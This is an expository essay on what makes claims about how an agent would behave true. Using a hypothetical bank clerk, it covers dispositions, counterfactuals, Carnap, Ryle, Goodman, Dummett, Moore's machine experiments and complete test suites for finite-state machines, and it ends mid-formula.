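# What makes it true that an agent would behave in a certain way

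## The question and the ideas it needs

People often make claims about what a person, an animal or a machine would do in circumstances that have never arisen, and they treat many of these claims as true. Suppose nobody has ever offered a certain bank clerk a bribe, but her colleagues say she would refuse one. They mean to state a fact about her, not just to compliment her. Yet she has never refused a bribe and perhaps never will. Philosophers have long disagreed about what, if anything, makes such a claim true.

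Three questions about the clerk are easy to confuse. The question of meaning is what her colleagues commit themselves to when they say that she would refuse. The question of truth is what in her or around her makes them right, if they are right. The question of knowledge is how anyone could find out. Making her an offer would help, but it would show only how she responds to that sum from that stranger on that afternoon.

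These questions can have separate answers. The colleagues understand their own sentence, and after twenty years of working with her they may well know that it is true, but have no idea what makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmakers* (2013) points out that a speaker can know that something is true without knowing everything about what makes it true, and that finding out often takes empirical research. People knew that glass breaks easily long before anyone knew about molecular bonds.

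### The basic terms

The colleagues' claim is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would happen if something were the case. Despite the name, the "if" part need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives an example in which someone says that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he shows now. This remark can be evidence that Jones did swallow arsenic.

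The contrast with indicative conditionals, which concern what is actually so, is more important. Suppose auditors establish that no illicit money reached the clerk last week. They can then safely say, "If someone offered her a bribe last week, she did not collect it." They could say the same of the most corrupt clerk in the city if she too received nothing. But their finding does not establish the counterfactual "If someone had offered her a bribe last week, she would not have collected it," and only the counterfactual seems to have anything to do with her character.

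A disposition is a property tied to how its bearer would respond in certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. Philosophers call the triggering condition the stimulus (a blow to a glass, say) and the response the manifestation (the glass shatters). A glass can stay fragile for centuries without ever breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing an object does seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. Two objects can therefore differ in their dispositions even if they have always done the same things, which is odd. Nelson Goodman found dispositions "ethereal" compared with properties like size and shape.

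The clerk's honesty also looks like a disposition, with an offer as stimulus and a refusal as manifestation. But "honest", like "fragile", covers several stimuli and manifestations. A fragile thing may crack or collapse as well as shatter, and it may break when twisted as well as when struck. An honest clerk also owns up to her mistakes and hands in a forgotten umbrella. Philosophers often replace the everyday word with a phrase that specifies both stimulus and manifestation, such as "the disposition to refuse a bribe in response to an offer". On the simple conditional analysis, having that disposition consists in the truth of the counterfactual "if the clerk were offered a bribe, she would refuse it". The analysis has met serious objections, so it is safer to treat the disposition and the counterfactual as two things that usually go together.

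Categorical properties are supposed to concern how a thing is, whereas dispositions concern how it would respond. A 2012 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions lists roundness and being made of wood as clear cases of categorical properties, but says it is unclear what such cases have in common. For the clerk, the obvious candidate for a categorical property is the physical layout of her brain.

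A disposition's causal basis is the property that would join with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's 1982 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses, covers both "surefire" and probabilistic dispositions. If a disposition is surefire, its basis and the stimulus are together causally sufficient for the manifestation, and if it is probabilistic, they are sufficient only for a certain chance of it. The same disposition can have different bases in different things. Some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. Similarly, one clerk may refuse from conviction and another from fear of the auditors, and a customer could not tell them apart. Conviction and fear seem to be dispositions themselves, and the definition leaves open whether a causal basis can itself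 be a disposition or must be categorical.

A thing has its intrinsic properties because of how it is in itself, while its extrinsic properties depend at least partly on other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) illustrates the difference with mass, which is intrinsic, and weight, which is extrinsic. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, but his death did not in itself change her intrinsic properties.

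David Lewis used exact duplicates to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic properties. An exact duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, but will differ in some extrinsic ones if its surroundings are different. This explains duplicates and intrinsic properties in terms of each other. Attempts to define "intrinsic" more independently have run into problems, though most philosophical uses of the idea do not depend on a precise analysis.

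An atom-for-atom copy of the clerk, assembled this morning, would have her mass and her brain, and would seem to remember two decades at the counter. But the copy would have no job, no mother, and no record of twenty years without taking a bribe. If only the clerk's *present intrinsic* state counts, then her past matters only through the traces it has left in her.

A truthmaker is something in the world in virtue of which a claim is true. Making a claim true is different from causing what it describes. A strict upbringing may have caused the clerk's honesty without being what makes it true today that she would refuse. One truth can have several truthmakers, and philosophers disagree about which truths have truthmakers at all.

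David Armstrong held that a truthmaker must necessitate the truth it makes true. He reasoned that if a proposed truthmaker could exist while the claim was false, it was insufficient by itself and something had to be added to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on truthmakers judges his argument circular because it assumes that only necessitation is enough. It is still useful to ask what would have to be added to any proposed truthmaker to guarantee that the claim is true.

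Necessitation may not be enough either, because something can settle whether a claim is true without being its truthmaker. In Barry Smith's example, God wills that John kiss Mary now. The willing guarantees that John is kissing Mary, but it does not make that claim true. The natural candidate for the truthmaker is the kiss.

Finally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix how things go from then on. The entry distinguishes this from fatalism, the view that certain events are destined to occur no matter what anyone does. A clerk fated to refuse would refuse even if she tried to accept, whereas in a deterministic world she refuses because of how she deliberates, and earlier conditions fix that deliberation. Determinism is also a thesis about the world as a whole, so it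 does not imply that the clerk's own state alone fixes her answer, which might depend partly on the weather or the stranger's tone of voice.

### The thesis about present state

Many people find it natural to think that the clerk's present intrinsic state settles what she would do if someone offered her a bribe. When her colleagues say that she would refuse, they seem to be describing her, not the stranger or the bank. In terms of duplicates, the thesis is that any duplicate of her would do what she would do. It needs at least three additions before anyone can assess it.

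What an agent is disposed to do depends partly on the laws of nature. Consider an exact duplicate of a fragile glass in a world whose laws make such an object bend and spring back when struck. The duplicate has all the original's intrinsic properties but is not disposed to break. Likewise, under sufficiently different laws, an exact duplicate of the clerk might be unable to speak, let alone refuse. Lewis therefore claimed only that exact duplicates *subject to the same laws* have the same dispositions. This condition matters if the laws could have been different while things kept their properties. It adds little if, as some philosophers hold, a property brings the same dispositions with it in every possible world.

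The imagined situation also needs a full enough description. Goodman noticed that even "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the room has oxygen, that the match is dry, and so on with no obvious end. He also noticed that adding conditions to the "if" clause can reverse the conclusion. For example, these three claims can all be true: the clerk would refuse a bribe; perhaps she would take one if kidnappers were holding her son for ransom; and she would refuse if they were holding him but she had just heard that the police had found him.

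To fill in the description, we have to drop some actual facts as well as add the offer. One actual fact is that she refused no bribe today, and if we keep it, we cannot conclude that she would have refused. Goodman suggested keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the supposition. But the natural explanation of "cotenable" is that these facts would still hold if the supposition were true, which is another counterfactual.

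Determinism makes the difficulty worse. If the actual past and the laws of nature guarantee that no offer comes, then imagining an offer requires imagining some difference in the past or the laws.

Whether such a sentence is true also depends on the speaker's purposes. W. V. Quine observed that one can say that Caesar, in command in the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb, if the topic is his ruthlessness, or catapults, if the topic is his weaponry. When the clerk's colleagues say that she would refuse, they have in mind something like the ordinary run of offers rather than a single complete situation, and the conversation determines what counts as ordinary. Her state could therefore settle her answer in every fully described situation without settling, by itself, whether the colleagues' sentence is true.

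The last addition is a position on chance. Her state, the laws and the situation may determine that she refuses, or they may only make a refusal likely. If they only make it likely, her state could fix the exact chance and still leave the outcome open. Is "she would refuse" true if the chance is 95 per cent? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals describes two opposed policies. Hannes Leitgeb allows such a claim to be true when the chance is high enough. Alan Hájek requires the highest possible chance, and accepts that most everyday counterfactuals are then false, because quantum mechanics leaves a minute chance of bizarre events.

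Leitgeb's policy also has a drawback. Suppose a 90 per cent chance is high enough for truth. Suppose too that if twenty strangers approached the clerk, she would have a 95 per cent chance of refusing each one, independently of the rest. Then it is true of each stranger that she would refuse him. But the chance that she would refuse all twenty is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so it is not true that she would refuse them all.

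With the three additions in place, the thesis can take a more exact form. Let *c* be the clerk as she now is, and *d* any exact duplicate of her under the same laws. Let *S* describe the surroundings, from now until the moment of reply, in enough detail to cover everything outside her that bears on her answer. Then for every such *S* and every response *R*:

- where the laws determine the outcome, *c* would give *R* in *S* if and only if *d* would;
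- where the laws give only chances, the chance of *R* in *S* is the same for *c* as for *d*.

The version for chances is much weaker, since it allows the clerk to refuse and her duplicate to accept in exactly the same situation. Both versions allow behavior to depend on surroundings. A clerk who would refuse only with a police officer beside her still satisfies the thesis.

The thesis is too easy to defend if *S* includes everything that could make a difference and the laws are deterministic. An exact duplicate of the clerk, in the same place in an exact duplicate of her surroundings, would then give the same answer. The open questions are how much *S* can leave out before duplicates answer differently, what to say when the answer is a matter of chance, and whether a state that settles the clerk's answer is also what makes the claim about her true.

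### The main answers

On one view, the truthmaker is a categorical basis, such as the layout of the clerk's brain, which together with the laws of nature would lead from an offer to a refusal. Defenders of Humean supervenience say it is the pattern of local categorical facts throughout the world, which they take to fix both the laws and the counterfactuals. Others credit the clerk with an irreducible power, a property whose nature is to produce certain effects and which has no deeper categorical basis. A few philosophers accept brute counterfactual truths, sometimes called "counterfacts", and hold that nothing more basic makes it true that she would refuse. Those who follow Ernest Adams in denying that conditionals have truth conditions think there is no truth here to explain. On their view, the colleagues are confident of a refusal on the supposition of an offer. As Edgington (2008) describes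 it in *Counterfactuals*, a conditional belief of this kind is not a belief that something is the case.

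## The 1930s to 1959: defining traits by tests

In the 1930s philosophers tried to define traits by the tests that reveal them. Rudolf Carnap and other members of the Vienna Circle had held that a sentence has meaning only if observation could verify it, but Carnap came to think this too strict. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) pointed out that even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies endlessly many predictions about further observations. Observers can check only some of them, so they never finally verify the sentence. They confirm it more and more until they decide to accept it. But Carnap still tied meaning to possible confirmation, and disposition words were awkward for him because people apply them to things that nobody has tested.

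### The burnt match

The obvious way to define "soluble in water" by a test is to say that a thing is soluble if and only if it dissolves whenever it is put in water. Carnap read this "whenever" as the material conditional of formal logic, on which "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The conditional is therefore true whenever A is false, and it requires no connection between A and B.

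In Carnap's example, he burned up a wooden match yesterday. The match was not soluble, since wood does not dissolve. But it never went into water, and now it never can, so "if the match goes into water at this time, it dissolves then" is true of every time because its first half is always false. The definition therefore makes the match soluble, along with everything else that never gets wet. If "insoluble" means that a thing stays whole whenever it goes into water, the match is insoluble too. By parallel definitions, a clerk who is never offered a bribe is both incorruptible (she refuses every bribe she is offered) and corrupt (she accepts every one).

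The definition could instead require that the thing has gone into water and dissolved. Then every untested thing counts as insoluble, including a sugar lump that stayed dry until it burned. Carnap thought scientists want neither result, since they would like to leave the untested cases open until they know more.

He therefore gave up on defining the word and introduced it with what he called a reduction sentence: if *x* goes into water at any time *t*, then *x* is soluble if and only if *x* dissolves at *t*. In symbols, with *W* for going into water, *D* for dissolving and ⊃ for the material conditional:

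*W(x, t)* ⊃ (*Soluble(x)* ≡ *D(x, t)*)

The test now comes before the word "soluble". If a sugar lump is put in tea and dissolves, it follows that the lump is soluble, and if a pebble is put in and stays whole, that the pebble is not. The burnt match never meets condition *W*, so the whole sentence is true whether or not the match is soluble, and nothing follows about its solubility. Carnap accepted this. He held that the word has no meaning yet for such a case, not that the match has some solubility we cannot discover.

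Further laws can shrink the gap. Suppose we add the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both not. Other pieces of wood have stayed whole in water, so the match was not soluble. A gap remains for substances that have never been put in water, though another law might shrink it too. Carnap acknowledged that scientists discover these laws among tested things and then decide to use the word "soluble" so that the laws also hold for untested things. The match's insolubility is thus partly a discovery and partly a convention, which is hard to accept if you think the match would have stayed whole in water whatever anyone decided about words.

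It is also hard to find a law that would let us infer whether the clerk is honest from a test of someone else. One candidate is that two people of the same makeup are either both honest or both not. If "the same makeup" means exact duplication, this is close to Lewis's claim about duplicates, but it is useless in practice because no one has tried to bribe a duplicate of the clerk. If it means something looser, such as the same upbringing, the law is probably false.

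Carnap also saw that one property can have several tests. Physicists can measure an electric current by the heat it produces in a wire, by how far it moves a magnetic needle, or by how much silver it separates from a solution. Each method has its own reduction sentence, and together these sentences have factual consequences, such as that a certain movement of the needle goes with a certain quantity of silver. Anyone who introduces "honest" by several tests is similarly committed to the tests agreeing. If they disagree, as with a clerk who hands in lost umbrellas but takes bribes, the same person would count as both honest and not honest.

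Even a single test carries this risk if people repeat it. Carnap's sentence for solubility doesn't specify when something is soluble, so the parallel sentence for honesty would imply that a clerk who refuses on Monday and accepts on Thursday is both honest and not honest. We could instead call her honest at a particular time, but then her refusal on Monday shows only that she was honest on Monday.

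### Ryle's inference tickets

Gilbert Ryle was more interested in how people use trait words than in how the words get their meaning. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the assumption that every true statement reports something that exists or is happening. On that assumption, "This sleeping man knows French" must report something about him now. Since he is not visibly speaking or reading French, people may be tempted to suppose that some hidden activity involving French is happening in his mind.

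Ryle's alternative starts from scientific laws, which he suggested are like season tickets that entitle their holders to travel from one factual statement to another. Bacteriologists who discover a law linking a disease to a kind of bacterium can infer the bacterium from the disease, but they have not also discovered an invisible bond between the two. A disposition statement is not a law, because it mentions a particular thing or person, but Ryle thought it worked in a similar way. If we know that a lump of sugar is going into water, "This lump of sugar is soluble" entitles us to infer that it will dissolve, wherever and whenever this happens. "She is honest" entitles the clerk's colleagues to predict that she will refuse if an offer comes, and to explain her refusal afterwards.

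These tickets allow exceptions. We would not take back "He knows French" if the man failed to answer when drunk or in a panic, or could not follow a highly technical treatise. We expect only that he will usually cope with most ordinary tasks in French. This seems closer to how people talk about character than Carnap's reduction sentence, on which a single failed test settles the matter. Allowing exceptions also makes such claims harder to refute, since a defender can always call the occasion unusual.

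Ryle distinguished highly specific dispositions from generic ones. Cigarette-smokers and ruminants each do roughly one sort of thing. A greedy person does many sorts of things, and an elastic object may contract after stretching, expand after compression or bounce. Ordinary verbs reflect the difference. A smoker can be smoking now, but a grocer is never "grocing", only weighing tea or selling sugar, and nobody infers that grocing is a hidden activity. Ryle thought that philosophers made this mistake about "know" and "believe". They looked for a single act of knowing, could not observe one, and located it inside the knower. On his account, it would be equally misguided to look inside the clerk for an act of being honest that accompanies her honest deeds.

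This is a good argument against hidden *episodes*, but a weaker one against a standing state. Suppose that neither of two clerks has ever received an offer, but one would refuse it and the other would accept. A prediction of refusal would be right about the first and wrong about the second. Ryle observed that we often know that a wire conducts electricity without having found any hidden process in it, and that finding one would be useful only because it entitled us to make the same predictions. These remarks concern what we know and what we can do with that knowledge, but they don't explain why the prediction is right about one clerk and wrong about the other. David Armstrong, whom Place (1999) lists among Ryle's critics, later argued that a state of the person must explain this.

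Actual behavior can sometimes supply the difference. Ryle held that "He is a cigarette-smoker" could be true only if statements like "He is smoking a cigarette now" were sometimes true. But the clerk has no habit of refusing bribes, so her case is more like the dry sugar's.

### The conditional and what it takes for granted

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions, others kept looking for a definition in an extensional language, which has no conditional stronger than the material conditional. By the late 1950s most philosophers had concluded that no such definition existed, and attention turned to counterfactuals. "If the match had gone into water, it would have dissolved" is false even though the match never got wet, so a counterfactual definition correctly classes the match as not soluble. Carnap's first definition had wrongly classed it as soluble. This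 led to the simple conditional analysis, which equates having a disposition with the truth of the matching counterfactual. The entry lists Ryle, Goodman and Quine as explicit supporters.

The table shows how each proposal treats a wooden match and a sugar lump that both burned without ever touching water.

| Proposal | Match | Sugar lump |
|---|---|---|
| It dissolves whenever it goes into water (material conditional) | Soluble | Soluble |
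| It has gone into water and dissolved | Not soluble | Not soluble |
| Reduction sentence alone | No verdict | No verdict |
| Reduction sentence with the same-substance law | Not soluble | Soluble |
| Simple conditional analysis | Not soluble | Soluble |

The last two proposals differ over a new substance that has never been put in water. Carnap's doesn't settle whether the substance is soluble, while the simple conditional analysis does, as long as the counterfactual has a truth value. Philosophers later found counterexamples to the analysis in which something changes or blocks the response. In the 1950s, the more pressing problem was that nobody could say when a counterfactual is true.

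Goodman set out the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) with the example of a dry, well-made match that has enough oxygen around it. Nobody scratches it, and it does not light. Assume a law that all dry, well-made matches with enough oxygen light when scratched, and suppose that someone had scratched this one. If we keep the facts that it was dry, well made and surrounded by enough oxygen, the law implies that it would have lit. If we instead keep the facts that it was well made, had enough oxygen and did not light, the law implies that it would not have been dry.

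Both sets of facts are true and compatible with the scratching, yet everyone accepts the first conclusion and rejects the second. As Chateaubriand (2011) reconstructs it, Goodman's diagnosis was that the match's not lighting is compatible with the scratching but would not have been a fact if someone had scratched the match. His requirement of cotenability is meant to exclude such facts. But to exclude "it did not light" on this ground, we must already know that the match would have lit if scratched, which is the counterfactual we were trying to assess.

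The circularity is more direct for character traits. Suppose that honest clerks refuse bribes, and that an honest clerk refused none today because none was offered. If we imagine an offer and hold her honesty fixed, we conclude that she would refuse. If we instead hold fixed the fact that she refused nothing, we reach the absurd conclusion that she would have been dishonest if offered a bribe. It is natural to hold her honesty fixed, but on the simple conditional analysis, her honesty in this respect *is* the fact that she would refuse a bribe if offered one, so we would be assuming what we wanted to establish. To avoid this, we need some other fact to hold fixed, perhaps about her nervous system, and a law that connects it to refusing.

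### Was Jones brave?

Michael Dummett's paper "Truth" (1959) considers what follows if there is no such fact. Jones is dead and never met danger in his life. Was he brave? In the passage that Weisberger (1989) quotes in *Haack on Dummett*, two speakers dispute whether "Either Jones was brave or he was not" has to be true. One of them thinks that it does. The other's argument goes roughly as follows:

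1. "Jones was brave" means that if Jones had met danger, he would have acted bravely. "Jones was not brave" means that if he had met danger, he would *not* have acted bravely.
2. If either counterfactual is true, it is true in virtue of the sorts of facts that we ordinarily treat as grounds for asserting it. For bravery, these are facts about behavior.
3. It might be that however many facts of this sort we knew, none would be a ground for asserting either counterfactual.
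4. In that case neither counterfactual is true, and Jones was neither brave nor not brave.

The third step requires that even a complete record of Jones's life would contain no grounds for an answer, not merely that the evidence has been lost. If the record shows him facing down a bully at school or shrinking from every argument, it may well contain such grounds. If it contains none, Jones is in the position of Carnap's match before anyone adds the same-substance law.

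The first step also matters. "It is not true that he would have acted bravely" is weaker than "He would not have acted bravely", and the argument allows the first to be true when the second is not. Someone who accepts what philosophers now call conditional excluded middle, the principle that either the outcome would follow or it would not, will say that this is impossible.

Dummett's model was intuitionism, a school of mathematics on which a statement is true only if there is a proof of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett* explains that intuitionists must then give up some ordinary inferences. Dummett's argument about Jones has the same consequence. Suppose Jones's sister always said that he was brave and his brother always said that he was not. We would ordinarily infer that one of them was right. On Dummett's argument we cannot, because we are not entitled to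 assume that Jones was either brave or not brave.

Most people will feel that something has gone wrong. A realist holds that there is a truth about Jones, whether or not anything could reveal it, and that his character determines that truth. *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, a teaching guide to a later paper of Dummett's, gives the realist's reply that brave behavior is the *result* of being brave, and so is the best evidence of it. If someone never faces danger, we lack that evidence, but the person may still be brave.

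Dummett thought this reply had a serious drawback. As Weisberger explains it, the realist has to believe in some "spiritual mechanism" of character that makes the claim about Jones true. But we learned to use "brave" by attending to what people do, so if a hidden mechanism makes "Jones was brave" true, the word has a meaning we never gave it.

This objection seems to confuse what a sentence means with what makes it true. The discovery of molecular bonds did not show that "fragile" had meant something else. Similarly, we could learn "brave" from people's conduct and use it for whatever in them produces that conduct, without knowing what that is. It could be a structure in Jones's brain, so it need not be anything spiritual.

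The tests themselves also depend on counterfactuals. In his half of Scruton and Wright's *Truth Conditions and Criteria* (1976), Roger Scruton noted that even checking whether all the men in a room are over six feet tall relies on laws and on counterfactual truths about how men respond to tests. Similarly, to count a soldier's advance under fire as brave, we have to rule out that he advanced calmly only because he had failed to notice the shooting. A philosopher who holds that only behavior makes claims about bravery true therefore needs some counterfactuals to say which behavior counts.

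In "What Is a Theory of Meaning? (II)" (1976), Dummett claimed more generally that a counterfactual cannot be "barely true". If it is true, it must be true in virtue of something that we could state without using a counterfactual. This rules out the brute "counterfacts" that some philosophers accept, but a realist about Jones's bravery can agree with it and say that Jones's brain makes the counterfactual true. Dummett's claim leaves Jones neither brave nor not brave only if we add the premise that the truthmaker must be behavior, and that premise is much easier to doubt.

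The realist still has to say what character is. If Jones's character is just his tendency to act bravely in danger, then appealing to it restates the counterfactual without explaining it. If it is an underlying state of his brain, it could explain the counterfactual, but it might not give a simple yes or no answer to whether he was brave. "Brave" is a generic word in Ryle's sense, because it covers many kinds of behavior. Jones's brain might have been such that he would have run into a burning house for a stranger but fled from a large dog. In that case, even a complete account of his brain state would not tell us whether to call him brave.

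## From 1954: what finitely many tests can show

Jones's record contained no tests of his courage, but even a long record of tests fits conflicting claims about what someone would do. Suppose investigators posing as customers have offered the clerk 300 bribes over the years, and she has refused every one. Her refusals fit equally well with the claim that she always refuses bribes and the claim that she refuses them until the end of 2030 and accepts them afterwards.

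### Green and grue

Goodman generalized the difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the book with the unlit match, and called it the new riddle of induction. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that people have examined so far is green, so every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence so far equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds that nobody examines before the date. David Hume had asked why the past should be any guide to the future. Goodman's riddle remains even for someone who is sure that the future will resemble the past, because that person still has to decide in which respects it will.

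According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the riddle shows that learning by induction requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which we may extend from observed cases to new ones, from non-projectible ones. Goodman answered the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date by arguing that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Exchanging green and blue in the definition of "grue" gives the definition of "bleen". People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

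Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes our practice well, but it makes the history of our language a guide to what emeralds will do. Others prefer the simpler hypothesis, but they have to assume that the truth is simple in our vocabulary rather than in the grue speakers'. Still others argue that green is a more natural property than grue, because green things resemble one another, whereas examining a green emerald early does not make it any more like a blue one. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists unnaturalness among the possible faults of "grue". The appeal to naturalness assumes that some properties are objectively more natural than others and that we can tell which.

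Frank Jackson's "Grue" (1975) is especially relevant to the clerk because it relies on a counterfactual. Jackson argued that we should not extend a pattern to new cases if we know that the observed cases would not have fitted it had they been like the new ones. The emeralds we have examined are grue, but we know they would not have been grue if nobody had examined them in time, since they would still have been green. To use the same argument about the clerk, we would have to know that she would still have refused Monday's offer if it had come in 2031, which is what the doubter questions.

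The rival hypothesis is more plausible for agents than for emeralds, because agents can respond to the date. If a clerk's pension becomes secure at the end of 2030, "refuses until then" may be a simple and natural description of what she is disposed to do. We need to know something about her beyond the 300 refusals before we can dismiss it. The riddle is about which predictions the evidence supports, whereas Saul Kripke later used a similar puzzle to ask what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another.

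### Moore's closed boxes

The problem is easier for simple machines. A finite-state machine has a finite number of internal states and a table that gives its output and next state for each combination of state and input. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) use a turnstile as an example in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. When the turnstile is locked, a push produces the output "locked" and changes nothing, while a coin produces no output but unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a push lets the user through. Suppose it then locks again, and that extra coins have no effect while it is unlocked.

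The table and the present state determine how such a machine would respond to any sequence of inputs, so the counterfactuals about it certainly have truth values. The remaining question is how much an experimenter can learn about the machine only by supplying inputs and watching outputs. Edward F. Moore took this up in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956).

Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same results. Let *N* be the number of inputs in the experimenter's longest test. The new machine has a copy of the original's table and a counter that goes up by one with each input. It produces the same outputs as the original for the first *N* inputs and different ones after that, so no test is long enough to reveal the difference. The new machine has to keep track of both the original's state and the count,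 so if the original has *n* states, the new one needs at most *n*(*N* + 1) and is also a finite-state machine.

The proof also shows that the rival hypothesis requires a clerk who keeps count, because she must refuse 300 offers and accept the next one. Suppose instead that a clerk works like a finite-state machine with at most 300 states, and that all the offers are the same. Over 300 offers she passes through 301 states, counting the one she started in, so at least one state must occur twice. From then on she repeats the same cycle of states and answers. Those answers were all refusals, so she will refuse for as long as the offers continue. A clerk who accepts the 301st offer needs 301 states, one for each number of past refusals from 0 to 300.

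Here a bound on the number of states narrows down the hypotheses that fit the tests, as others wanted simplicity to do. This doesn't fully avoid Goodman's riddle, because the number of states depends on counting a refusal in 2029 and a refusal in 2031 as the same output. But the bound is a definite assumption about the machine, and engineers sometimes have grounds for it.

With several kinds of input, identification takes longer but is still possible in suitable cases. If two machines with at most *m* states each ever respond differently, they do so on some sequence of at most 2*m* − 1 inputs. To prove this, we put all the states of both machines, at most 2*m*, into one group. We split the group by how the states respond to one input, then split the resulting groups by how they respond to sequences of two, and so on. Once an extra input splits nothing, no later one will, so the splitting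 ends after at most 2*m* − 1 rounds. An experimenter who can restart the machine can therefore run every sequence of this length and learn everything about how it would behave. For ten states and two kinds of input, there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, such sequences.

Moore showed that the experimenter doesn't need restarts if every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of inputs. Without restarts or this property, a bound on the number of states may not help. For example, a safe that locks permanently after one wrong digit allows only one guess.

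Another of Moore's theorems is less well known but bears directly on an agent's *present* state. In some machines, any two states respond differently to some test, yet no test on a single machine can reveal which state it started in, even if the experimenter knows the whole table. For example, suppose we know that the clerk is in one of three states:

- In the honest state, she refuses both cash and gifts, and stays honest.
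- In the cash state, she accepts cash and refuses gifts, but any offer frightens her into the honest state.
- In the gift state, she accepts gifts and refuses cash, and again any offer frightens her into the honest state.

Suppose she is honest. If we offer cash, she refuses, as she would have done in the gift state. She is now honest in either case, so offering a gift later can't show us which state she started in. If we offer a gift first, we can't rule out the cash state for the same reason. We know how she will behave from now on, but we can never establish that she would have refused both offers this morning. We could if we had two exact duplicates of her, by offering cash to one and a gift to the other. Moore allowed for this with what he called multiple experiments, which use several copies of a machine in the same state.

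### Building a complete test suite

Engineers usually have a specification of what a machine should do and want to find out whether the machine they built meets it. They can use a test suite, a finite set of input sequences, that is complete for some class of machines. This means that any machine in the class that passes every test matches the specification on all of the infinitely many possible sequences. Vaandrager and Melse call such a class a fault domain, and by Moore's argument it can't include every machine.

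Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978) independently found a way to build complete suites for machines with at most *k* more states than the specification. Engineers call it the W-method. In the form that Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe, it has three ingredients:

1. A *state cover* contains, for each state in the specification, a sequence of inputs that leads there from the start. For the turnstile, this could be the empty sequence, which leaves it locked, and a single coin, which unlocks it.
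2. A *characterization set* contains, for any two states that behave differently, a sequence on which they do so. For the turnstile, a single push is enough.
3. Each test consists of a sequence from the state cover, then any string of up to *k* + 1 inputs, then a sequence from the characterization set.

The arbitrary inputs in the middle are there to find hidden states. If the machine has at most *k* extra states, each of them can be reached from a state that the cover reaches by a sequence of at most *k* inputs. One more input tests each transition out of a hidden state, and the final sequence checks which state that transition led to.

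If we assume the turnstile has only two states, it needs just three tests after we drop any that are the beginning of a longer one: push–push, coin–coin–push and coin–push–push. A push at the start gets the response "locked", while a push after a coin lets the user through, so the turnstile must be in a different state in each case. The final push in each test then shows which of the two states the previous input led to. The three tests, with eight inputs in total, are therefore enough to determine how the turnstile would respond to any sequence of coins and pushes.

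The result depends on the assumption about states. A turnstile with a third state could unlock itself after two pushes and still pass all three tests. Allowing for one extra state requires six tests, including push–push–push, which catches this fault. Allowing for *k* extra states requires 3 × 2^*k* tests, so each extra state doubles the number, and 20 extra states require more than three million.

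This growth is exponential because the middle of a test can be *any* string of inputs, and each added position multiplies the number of possible strings by the number of available inputs. Vasilevskii and Chow's achievement was to keep the suite's size polynomial in the size of the specification for a fixed *k*. But Vaandrager and Melse point out that testers usually have no sensible way to limit *k* to a small number. One more yes-or-no variable can double the number of states in a program, and 20 such variables allow more than a million combinations.

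The W-method also assumes that the same input in the same state always has the same effect. Kocsis and colleagues extend it to nondeterministic machines, in which an input may lead to any of several states. Their tests compare machines by whether each can accept a sequence on at least one possible run. A single trial of an actual nondeterministic machine may not reveal whether it can. If the clerk sometimes wavers, a single refusal does not rule out that she could have accepted the same offer in the same state.

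### One code in a million

Suppose a keypad with ten digits should show a red light at every key press, but a faulty one shows a green light when someone enters 402917. Any wrong digit sends the faulty keypad back to the beginning. The correct keypad has one state and the faulty one has six, one for each number of correct digits entered, from zero to five. The W-method with *k* = 5 therefore covers it. Since the specification has only one state, the tests need no extra inputs to reach states or tell them apart, and the suite consists of all one million six-digit sequences.

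Each of these tests is necessary, because for each code there is a faulty keypad that only that code's test catches. Even if the tester enters the digits in one continuous stream, each key press completes at most one six-digit sequence, so the tester still needs at least a million presses. Someone who tries 10,000 different codes at random has a one per cent chance of finding the fault. Vaandrager and Melse note that Moore had already introduced combination-lock machines like this, so he knew how large complete test suites become.

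They propose limiting how far away the hidden states are, not how many there are. They define fault domains in which every state is at most *k* inputs away from a state that a chosen set of sequences reaches, and prove that the W-method is complete for these much larger classes. The million keypad tests therefore catch any faulty keypad whose states all lie within five key presses of the start, even though it could have as many as 111,111 states. But a keypad with a seven-digit code has a state six presses away, and it passes all million tests.

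The clerk could also have something like a code. She might refuse everyone except an old school friend who asks for a small favor on the evening after the bank passes her over for promotion. Nobody can try every combination of friend, favor and evening. Unlike the keypad, she also does not return to her starting state between trials.

### Three hundred refusals

Instead of trying everything, a tester can sample. Let *p* be the chance that the clerk accepts an offer drawn at random from some range of offers. If the draws are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that she refuses all of *n* offers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. We then look for the largest *p* at which an unbroken run of refusals would still have a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

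(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

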